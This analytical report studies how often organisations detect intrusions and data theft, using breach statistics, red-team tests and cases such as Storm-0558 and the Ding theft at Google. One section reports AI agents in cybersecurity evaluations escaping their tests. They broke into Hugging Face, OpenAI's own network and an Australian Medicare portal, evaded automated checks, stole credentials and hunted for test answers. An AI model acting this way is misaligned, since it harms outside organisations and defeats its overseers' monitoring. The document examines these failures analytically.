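Meurs and colleagues had overlapping lists for a different crime, ransomware attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. They matched victims by name across police reports, the records of a leading incident-response company and the websites where extortionists publish stolen data. The three lists contained 477 different attacks, including 57 on companies with more than 250 employees. The researchers estimated that another 81 attacks on companies of that size were on none of the lists, with a 95% interval of 55 to 123. The lists therefore included about 41% of the attacks on large companies, or between 32%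 and 51% given the interval.

The true uncertainty is wider, because the result also depends on which lists the researchers assume are related. For example, a company that hires incident responders may also be more likely to go to the police. The researchers' preferred model allowed for that link but not for a direct link between police reports and the extortionists' websites. Adding the second link raised the estimate of missing attacks on large companies from 81 to 169, which would mean the lists had captured only 25%. The researchers attribute the increase to unstable data about small companies, and when they left those companies out, the estimate returned to 81.

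Even a perfect count of this kind would not give *D* for espionage. Ransomware victims know about the attack because they can't open their files, so the missing attacks are ones they kept off the three lists. But victims don't know about many of the missing espionage cases.

The method would also be harder to apply to espionage. The natural lists would come from victims, government agencies and security firms, which regularly warn one another. These warnings would by themselves make the lists overlap heavily, and the estimate of hidden intrusions would be too low unless the model allowed for this. The estimate would also leave out any intrusion that none of these sources could have detected, such as one on a device that keeps no records.

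Surveys cannot count undetected breaches, because a company that has not noticed an intruder will answer that it has had no breach. They can reveal attacks that companies knew about but did not report, although the answers depend on definitions. In the Dutch statistics office's survey, an average of 3.2% of large companies a year reported ransomware attacks in 2021 and 2022, more than twice the 1.3% a year that Meurs and colleagues estimated. Meurs and colleagues regard the two results as broadly consistent, and suggest that the survey also picked up failed attacks and companies affected through a supplier.

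The most direct approach is to search networks without knowing whether they contain an intruder. In Kaspersky's searches, 30.8% of the incidents showed activity going back more than three months. In the oldest, criminals had been using three of a company's central login servers to mine cryptocurrency since the summer of 2021, and nobody noticed until May 2025. Companies had missed 60% of all the incidents found because their tools gave no high-confidence alert.

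These searches prove that long-hidden intrusions exist, but they do not show how common they are. To estimate *D*, we would also need to know how many intrusions the same companies had already caught, and have some assurance that the searchers found everything. The clients were also not a random sample. About 71% of the incidents were in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa, and 17% of the requests came from companies that had just had an incident.

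A search on a given day is also more likely to find a long intrusion than a short one, because an intrusion that lasts 400 days can be found on forty times as many days as one that lasts ten. The 30.8% therefore probably overstates the share of long intrusions among all intrusions at these companies. Late discovery has the opposite effect in annual reports, where it makes that share look too small.

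### Breaches that companies kept quiet

Some breaches are missing from public records because the company decided not to disclose them. Detection is the first step in verifying a no-theft pledge, and in these cases the company detects the theft, but the people who monitor the pledge never learn of it.

Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, divide breaches into four layers: those that become public, those the company reports but that do not become public, those it detects but does not report, and those it never detects. To estimate the hidden layers, they compare US states' laws on reporting the loss of personal data. They assume that companies in the same industry suffer breaches equally often in every state, so that differences in the public record reflect the law.

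On this assumption, states whose attorney general publishes companies' letters had 43% more public breaches than they would otherwise have had. A duty to inform credit agencies raised the number by 34%, while excusing companies from reporting when they judge harm unlikely lowered it by 21%. The model predicted that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015 if every state had the rules that reveal the most breaches, compared with the 781 that did. By this estimate, about 62% of the breaches that strict laws would have exposed became public.

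The estimate does not include breaches that companies never detected, for which Bisogni and colleagues have only indirect evidence. Retailers and other businesses had the lowest breach rate of the five sectors, but an unusually high share of their breaches came from hacking. The researchers take this as a sign that these businesses miss many breaches, though the low rate could also mean they suffer fewer. Reporting laws focus on personal data, and Verizon notes that companies may not have to report secrets stolen by spies.

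In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) used share prices to study companies' silence about attacks. They collected 276 attacks on 156 companies listed in the United States between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider discovered it. Companies described the remaining 86 attacks as immaterial.

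Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders exposed one that it had withheld. The researchers conclude that companies tend to withhold the more serious attacks, which would mean that the public record omits a larger share of serious attacks than of minor ones.

The study's best-known figure, 40%, is the probability of a hidden attack at which a manager in its model is indifferent between disclosing an attack and hiding it. It is easy to misread as the share of attacks that companies hide. In the model, investors who hear nothing reduce the share price by the probability of a hidden attack multiplied by the average damage of hidden attacks. A manager discloses an attack if the news would lower the price by no more than that. At the point of indifference the two reductions are equal, so the probability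 is the damage of the worst attack worth disclosing divided by the average damage of hidden ones.

To estimate the damage at that point, Amir and colleagues assumed that disclosed damages are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, which makes the maximum twice the average. This gives 2 × 0.72 / 3.56, or about 40%. So companies start to disclose when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that an attack has happened.

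The figure is uncertain even in that sense. The average fall of 0.72% is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the fall of 3.56% may partly be a punishment for keeping quiet. The data omit attacks that companies successfully kept secret, so the 47 withheld cases are no guide to how many there were. Few of the recorded attacks resembled the theft of AI technology. Three quarters exposed confidential information such as card details and passwords, and intellectual property theft was counted together with attacks that shut down services, in a category of 58 cases.

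More encouragingly for AI developers, high-technology companies made up 22% of the companies that disclosed attacks but only 9% of those that withheld them. Amir and colleagues suggest that such companies may face a greater risk of lawsuits if they stay silent, or may find attacks faster. However, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary by the same researchers, gives litigation as the probable reason for withholding, because lawsuits follow almost every disclosure.

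Surveys of security staff also provide evidence, though less precise, that some breaches are concealed. Bitdefender's *2026 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2026), a security vendor's survey of 1,200 professionals, reports that 55% of security teams had been told to keep a breach quiet. This figure does not give the share of breaches that were concealed, because a team told to keep one quiet may have reported all its others.

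Brau and colleagues looked for undisclosed breaches by tracking criminals' offers on the dark web to sell data from companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 2020 and early 2025. They counted a "shadow breach" when offers rose more than three standard deviations above the company's own average in at least three of four consecutive weeks, with no disclosed breach within a year. They found 245 shadow breaches and 215 disclosed ones.

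Only 81 of the disclosed breaches were accompanied by enough offers to meet the test that the 245 shadow breaches met. Counting only those 81 gives a disclosure rate of about 25%, while counting every disclosed breach gives 47%. Both figures are rough, because the test misses most known breaches and can produce false alarms when sellers advertise old or invented data. Share prices fell by an average of 3.5% in the five weeks after a shadow breach began, which suggests that at least some shadow breaches were real.

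The data do not show whether the companies were unaware of these breaches or chose to stay silent. Companies that mentioned monitoring for cyber threats in their annual reports had a 42% predicted chance of disclosing a breach, compared with 14% for companies that did not. Better monitoring may have helped them notice breaches, but companies that write openly about security may also be more willing to admit them. In any case, a government that steals a model for its own use has no reason to offer it for sale.

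There is no sound estimate of *D* for espionage. Verizon warns that the true frequency of espionage "may be much higher" than its figures suggest, because espionage is hard to detect. The available methods depend on ransom demands, sales of stolen data, laws about personal information or searches of unrepresentative networks, and none of these shows how many spies were never caught. A sound estimate would require cases in which someone other than the defender knows how many intrusions took place, as the organisers of a security test do.

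## Security tests and AI-agent intrusions where the intruder kept the record

If an intruder publishes a complete list of break-ins, the victims' detection rate is simply the share of them who had noticed, with no need to estimate *D* first.

Unlike spies, red teams publish lists of their intrusions. Some AI developers did the same in 2026, after their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The developers had kept records of what the agents did, so they could look for intrusions that the victims had missed.

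### A simulated spy at a federal agency

In early 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested an unnamed federal civilian agency under a programme called SILENTSHIELD. CISA says that in these tests a red team imitates a state's hackers over a long period, without warning the target, and measures how long such intruders could stay in the network. The team then works with the target's staff to improve their defences.

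A CISA red team breached a federal agency, and the agency's staff noticed nothing for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. CISA then told them about the operation, Publicnow (2024) reports, so they never found the intruders themselves. The assessment took eight months, according to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024), so CISA and the agency presumably worked together for about three.

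Five months is a minimum, because the testers ended the intrusion on their own schedule and might otherwise have stayed another week or another year. Even so, they lasted longer than the median of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases for 2025, all of which were eventually detected.

The agency was poorly equipped to notice the intrusion. SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* lists a lack of proper log collection and too few barriers between parts of the network among the agency's weaknesses. An AI developer with good logs might do considerably better.

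A single test is also weak evidence of how often defenders succeed. Even if the agency had a 90% chance of noticing such an intruder, it would miss the intruder in one test out of ten. CISA may have less reason to publish an advisory about a test that the defenders stopped on the first day. If so, the published tests would make defenders look worse than they are.

CISA runs other tests at the target's request. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* covers one at a critical infrastructure organisation that wanted to assess its detection and response. At least some of its managers knew that a test was coming, even if the security staff did not. Any extra alertness would raise the detection rate above that for a surprise attack, so tests without notice are a better model for theft by a state. To estimate its own detection rate, a developer would need a series of tests without notice and would have to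 count the failures as well as the successes.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic began to check whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs, each one attempt by a model at a test task. By the next day, Anthropic had found six runs in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation.

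Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that ran the test environment knew about it. In the most serious case, the models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

The earliest intrusions date from April, so Anthropic found them 85 to 114 days later. It notified the three organisations, one of them a security company, on 27 July. When it published its account three days later, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic also writes more loosely that "the affected organizations" had not detected the activity, which could mean all three.

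Two misses out of two are compatible with quite good detection. Suppose that each organisation independently has the same chance *p* of noticing an intrusion. The chance that both miss is then (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 50%, both will miss in a quarter of such pairs, so it would not be surprising to see this happen once.

At 95% confidence, the highest detection rate consistent with the result is the rate *p* at which two misses would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)² = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 78%. The same calculation works for any number of misses with no detections.

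| Victims, all of whom missed the intrusion | Highest detection rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |

The federal agency belongs in the first row. If all three of Anthropic's victims missed the intrusions, the upper limit on the detection rate falls to 63%. It would take eight misses in a row to show that a given kind of organisation detects less than a third of intrusions.

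The two misses have a 44% chance of occurring if victims detect a third of intrusions and an 11% chance if victims detect two thirds. Someone who had thought those two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by four to one.

Misses should be counted by organisation, not by run. Four of the six runs tested the same staff and monitoring, so they are closer to one case than to four. Counting six separate misses would wrongly lower the limit to 39%.

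The victims were also easy targets. Anthropic says its models used only basic methods, and one of them scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's system. A company that is easy to enter probably watches its network less closely than a leading AI developer does, so these victims' failure to notice intrusions is weak evidence about whether a developer would notice one.

An error in the search itself, by contrast, would probably make victims seem better at noticing intrusions than they are. Anthropic identified all three incidents within two days, so software must have done most of the reading, and it may have overlooked an intrusion. The victim is more likely to have missed any such intrusion too, since a victim who noticed might have traced the activity and complained.

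### Hugging Face detected its intruder first

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI's technical report puts the first exposure of Hugging Face's internal credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The intrusion lasted about 58 hours.

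Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and says that the combination of several signals exposed the intruder. But according to noze's summary of the detailed timeline Hugging Face published later that month, several security tools raised signals during the attack, the alerts were rated too low in severity, and nobody put them together in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

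Fifty-eight hours is fast compared with the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases for 2025, but the agents still had time to download four private code repositories. OpenAI's timeline puts the main download at 00:50 on Monday, about 13 hours before the last recorded action. A developer that caught a thief of algorithmic secrets this quickly could close the security gap, but the thief would already have the secrets.

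Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were behind the attack, but not whose they were. It reported the intrusion to the police. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found while investigating a break-in on its own network. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

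Hugging Face also had its own evidence, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. It might have identified the culprit without help, though perhaps not as soon. A state that had stolen the same code would not have contacted Hugging Face to share what it knew, so attribution would have depended on clues like the server name.

OpenAI's agents also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services run by other companies, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that it would notify the services' owners, so some of them probably did not know yet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. We don't know which of these victims noticed, so we cannot add them to the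 count.

### The Medicare portal and the count so far

On 19 June, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had been asked to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

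OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They appear to have not known about the breach until then, 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

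The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

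| Victim | Agents entered | Victim noticed by itself | Developer noticed | Developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two organisations that Anthropic reached | April 2026 or later | No | 24 July | 27 July |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | Apparently not | By 12 August | 10 September |

One of the four victims noticed the intrusion. By the same calculation as before, the detection rate could still be as high as 75%, hardly lower than the limit from two misses alone. The four cases are also too different for an average to mean much. Hugging Face faced a large attack on its production systems, while the Medicare portal had one visitor that read some files and created a small test file.

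The three victims that missed their intruders learned of them from the developer, which amounted to adversary notification. If the developers had said nothing, these intrusions might never have entered any breach statistics.

The discoveries were also connected. Hugging Face's detection and OpenAI's own alarms led to OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's search. Through that search, two more organisations learned that their credentials had been stolen or that they had otherwise been broken into. This offers some support for the idea that a theft can come to light without the victim noticing. But Anthropic could find its intrusions only by searching its own records, and a government that suspected a foreign state of theft would not have access to that state's records.

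### How closely the agents resemble spies

A state's hackers would usually try harder to stay hidden than these agents did. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack on Hugging Face, and most of them failed, as Forlini notes. Failed attempts give defenders more to notice. That Hugging Face caught these agents is therefore poor evidence that it would catch a patient spy who used one stolen password and did little else.

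METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated the incident independently, found that the agents evaded automated checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A human spy would have reason to avoid both automated checks and people.

The length of an intrusion also affects detection, because a spy who remains for months gives the victim many more chances to notice. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking for an answer to a research question, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had set up continuing access. Short visits might make victims look worse at detection than they would be against a long intrusion, while noisy behaviour makes them look better. Four cases are too few to separate the two effects.

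Short visits are relevant to a no-theft pledge because someone who wants a document describing a training method may need access for only an hour. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered still had not noticed weeks or months later. These cases are less informative about the theft of model weights, which would take longer.

The SILENTSHIELD team behaved most like a spy, since it set out to imitate one for months. Its target was the least like an AI developer. Hugging Face is more like one because it works with AI models and has specialists who can build their own detection tools, but its business is sharing other people's models rather than guarding a few secret ones. The events inside OpenAI come closest to a test of a leading developer.

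### What OpenAI missed on its own network

The agents, which were OpenAI's own models, also broke into the company's research network. OpenAI received several warnings over nearly two months.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the security response did not learn how significant this was |
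| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests that day |
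| 20 July | Staff connected the activity to the breach at Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public the next day |

The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it. OpenAI admits that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The agents gained administrator-level control of OpenAI's internal service on 26 June. OpenAI's tools raised the first alert the next day, but staff did not recognise how far the compromise went until 5 July, nine days after the agents gained control. Nine days is also the 2025 median dwell time for intrusions that Mandiant's clients found themselves. If the 27 June alert counts as the first detection, the dwell time was about one day, although the intruders kept their access for another week.

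On 19 July the monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, before the worst of the damage. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert. Detection with a delay that long may satisfy the looser reading of effective verification, but a thief could copy a great deal in that time.

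Anthropic had records of the April intrusions but did not examine them closely enough to notice the problem until July. Once it started looking, it found the problem in two days. The company says watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal it sooner.

These failures are imperfect evidence about theft by outsiders, because staff had an innocent explanation for what they saw. The tests were supposed to make models look for security weaknesses, so staff would expect attack-like behaviour from a machine running one, but the same behaviour from an accountant's laptop would be alarming. Developers had also switched off some of their products' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and a developer may well watch the place where it stores model weights more closely than a test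 environment.

OpenAI also had trouble with two steps that would matter just as much with a foreign intruder: an on-call employee has to decide whether an alert is serious, and a team that sees something odd has to tell the people who can act on it. Staff might even mistake a theft for another agent that had strayed outside its test, which would help the thief.

The developers could also go back and read what their agents had done and, in many cases, the reasoning the agents had written down. A thief from outside would leave only the traces that the company's logs happened to keep, so a search like Anthropic's would be slower and would probably find less.

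OpenAI has since begun to change how it handles such warnings. According to its technical report, it plans to monitor its research systems more closely, set rules for when staff must escalate a warning, and clarify the authority to stop a test. Its record from May to July may therefore understate how quickly it would recognise an intruder now.

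## How known thefts from technology companies and AI developers came to light

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct their agents' intrusions because they held the agents' records. After a theft by people, the public knows only what the victim, prosecutors or reporters have revealed, which often leaves out when the theft began. Where the public record shows who first recognised a theft at a technology company or AI developer, outsiders did so at least as often as victims. The known delays range from two weeks to 19 months. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's model weights.

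### F5 and the missing start date

F5, a Seattle company, makes BIG-IP, a line of products that direct and protect traffic on corporate networks. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed on 15 October, F5 learned on 9 August that hackers working for a state had entered its systems. The hackers had kept "long-term, persistent access" to the environment where F5 develops BIG-IP and to the platform where its engineers share knowledge. They copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about security flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the copied files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their products.

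An AI developer would keep its training code and internal notes on methods in much the same kinds of system, so this is one of the closest known parallels to a state stealing algorithmic secrets. The filing gives no start date, so nobody can calculate a dwell time from it. It also doesn't say who noticed, since "learned" could mean an alert from F5's own software or a call from the FBI. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that the access lasted more than 12 months and credits F5's internal security team with the discovery, but F5's filing confirms neither.

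F5 told investors about the intrusion 67 days after learning of it. The US government knew by 12 September, day 34, when the Justice Department decided that a delay in public disclosure was warranted. For a no-theft pledge, when the government learns of a theft matters more than when the public does, because a government can respond to a theft without announcing it. After F5 disclosed the intrusion publicly, US and British cybersecurity agencies issued alerts, and a senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025).

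F5 blamed a "nation-state" without naming one. TechInformed relayed a Bloomberg report that US officials suspected a campaign based in China, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler later noted in an alert that the attack had been attributed to a China-based espionage group. F5 could establish that specific files had been taken. It says it has no evidence of access to other systems, such as its customer database, but this does not show that nobody entered them.

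### Microsoft's email intrusion, noticed by a customer

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China. The most detailed public account, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), reports that the group compromised mailboxes at 22 organisations and the personal accounts of 503 people connected with them. The board, a US panel of officials and private experts, cites several sources that link the group to the Chinese state.

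The State Department noticed first. On 15 June its security staff saw anomalies in access to its mail systems, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule searched a log of opened mailbox items, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service, as the State Department did.

Staff could easily have dismissed the alerts. The activity might have been normal, the rule had produced false alarms before, and staff rated the event as only moderate. But they investigated, and called Microsoft on 16 June.

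Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, which would make the dwell time at least 31 days. The board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft had based its date on logs that normally go back only 30 days. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. On 26 June, ten days after the State Department's call, it discovered that they were forging tokens, the digital passes that show a mail server that a user has signed in. Only Microsoft's identity system should have been able to issue them. The hackers had signed theirs with a secret key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open corporate and government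 mailboxes too.

Other victims learned of the intrusion from Microsoft, which notified a British organisation on 19 June, the US Commerce Department on 23 June, and individuals from around 4 July. One alert customer had exposed an intrusion that affected 21 other organisations, but finding them required Microsoft's records. According to the board, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

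### A stolen key whose theft nobody saw

The Microsoft case involved two thefts. The State Department detected the theft of its email within about a month. Nobody detected the earlier theft of the key, which Microsoft inferred from the forged tokens. When the board finished its review in March 2024, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, and assigned a team to each. They included an insider who stole the key when it was created and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the most probable explanation was that the key had ended up in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It later told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and corrected its public account in March 2024.

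Microsoft suspects that the theft is connected to an earlier intrusion by the same group. Between April and August 2021, the group was inside Microsoft's corporate network, using the account of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. The engineer's laptop had probably been compromised before the purchase. If the hackers took the key during that intrusion, Microsoft learned of the loss about two years later. Microsoft has no specific evidence for the link except that it knows of no other intrusion by the group.

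A signing key is a short piece of text, so stealing one is more like stealing a training method than copying a huge file of weights. Microsoft discovered the theft because Storm-0558 used the key on Microsoft's own service, where each forged token left a trace. A rival would use a stolen training method in its own data centre, where the victim would see no trace of it and might never learn of the theft.

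Other companies might have done better. The board found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that other cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked. The hackers were also less careful than before. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of the hackers' network had forced them onto simpler infrastructure, which was easier to identify once someone was looking.

### Linwei Ding's uploads at Google

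An employee committed the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, which described Google's AI chips, the machines that hold them and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. As far as the charges show, the files did not include model weights.

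Google ran software that monitored uploads, but Ding copied text and screenshots into the notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as the author's name and the document's source folder, according to The Wire China's coverage of the trial. The volume of records also made detection harder, because the software that tracks uploads and downloads logged six million events a day.

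Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when it noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files to another personal account on 2 December. Some contained information about employees, and Google worried that Ding might be about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator held a video call with Ding on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that all copies of the files were gone. The investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads, which Google's logs had recorded.

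At the time of the call, Ding was in China running a start-up. An intern had been scanning Ding's badge at the California office to hide the absence. Google's system meant to flag employees whose badge and computer were in different places failed to flag Ding. Google also restricted network access from China, but Ding had made the 2 December upload from there.

A tip exposed the larger theft. On 24 November Ding had pitched the start-up to investors at a public event in Beijing, boasting of experience with Google's computing platform. Someone outside Google, whose identity is not publicly known, told the company about the pitch in the last days of December. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour, and a search of past network activity then revealed the uploads of 2022 and 2023. By 29 December, the date in the indictment, 587 days had passed since the first upload and 241 since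 the last in the main series.

Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's home the next day, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Breach statistics could count the Google case as either internal or external detection. If the alert about the 66 files was the first detection, Google found the theft itself, after about 560 days. If detection means noticing the theft of the files that mattered, Google learned of it from an outsider. Mandiant's figures record only who first noticed signs of a break-in, so they would presumably count the case as internal. The second reading is more useful for verifying a no-theft pledge, because a company that closes its investigation after a signed promise has nothing to report.

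Google could reconstruct uploads from 19 months earlier because it had kept its logs well beyond the 90 days for which many organisations keep theirs, but it did not search them until someone gave it a reason to. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's handling of insider threats was "horrific". Google has more money and security staff than almost any company, so its failure to search the logs sooner weakens the argument that AI developers will notice thefts that ordinary companies miss. But Google may have learned from the case since, and developers have reason to guard model weights more closely than chip documents.

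Investigators needed time to establish how much had been taken, even after they had the files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files, and the February 2025 version counted twice as many. The later figure may reflect a fuller search or broader charges.

### From a conviction to a government

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the evidence included an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which Ding promised to help China reach an international level in computing power. Prosecutors also argued that Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

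Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August. He cited a lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, but left the trade secret convictions in place. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

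Even with the stolen files, years of messages and a full trial, prosecutors could not convince a criminal court that the theft was tied to a state. They also offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, according to The Wire China. Proving the theft would therefore not have proved a violation of a no-theft pledge. There may have been no violation, since an engineer who steals to start a company is not acting for a government merely because he hopes for its money.

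A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a government need not meet that standard in a dispute with another government. The US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network while Ding appeals, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding was also unusually conspicuous. The tip followed a speech he gave to investors, and a spy quietly passing the same documents to a state laboratory would have had no reason to speak to investors. Without the speech, Google would have had only the closed case about 66 files and his resignation on 26 December. Google might still have searched his logs because he was leaving, but he would soon have been in Beijing.

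### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also said it discovered a theft after the employee had resigned. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, it accused Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at its rival OpenAI, of copying confidential files from a work laptop to personal storage on 25 July. Li resigned three days later. According to the complaint, xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, when it reviewed logs from its security software.

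On that account, the company itself discovered the theft 17 days after it happened, much sooner than Google, which took 19 months. These are one side's allegations in a civil case, and they concern a move between two American companies, with no foreign state involved. By the time of the discovery on 11 August, Li had been gone for two weeks. Seventeen days is soon enough to sue and demand the files back, but a thief working for a state could have handed them over the same day.

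Companies have a reason to look harder at the records of people who leave, but no such reason when an insider copies a few documents and stays in the job, as Ding did for more than a year and a half.

### The break-in at OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The theft became public in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so no model weights were stolen. However, discussions among researchers are a likely place to find algorithmic secrets.

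OpenAI's executives had told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but the company had made that attribution by itself, and nobody outside could check it for about 15 months. If it was wrong, the government that would have had to complain about a broken pledge did not know about the theft.

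How OpenAI noticed the intrusion and how long the hacker had been inside remain unknown, so the case cannot be used to estimate detection speed. It is better evidence about what happens after detection, when a company decides whether to tell anyone.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find security flaws. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access. A handful of people in a private online chat group reportedly began using the model the same day.

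*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the leak. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access, so the group did not need to break through Anthropic's own defences. It guessed where the model was located, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training services.

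The group used the model for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. Its members revealed the breach themselves, out of enthusiasm for unreleased models. They gave the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. That wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the breach from the reporters, though it may have suspected one earlier.

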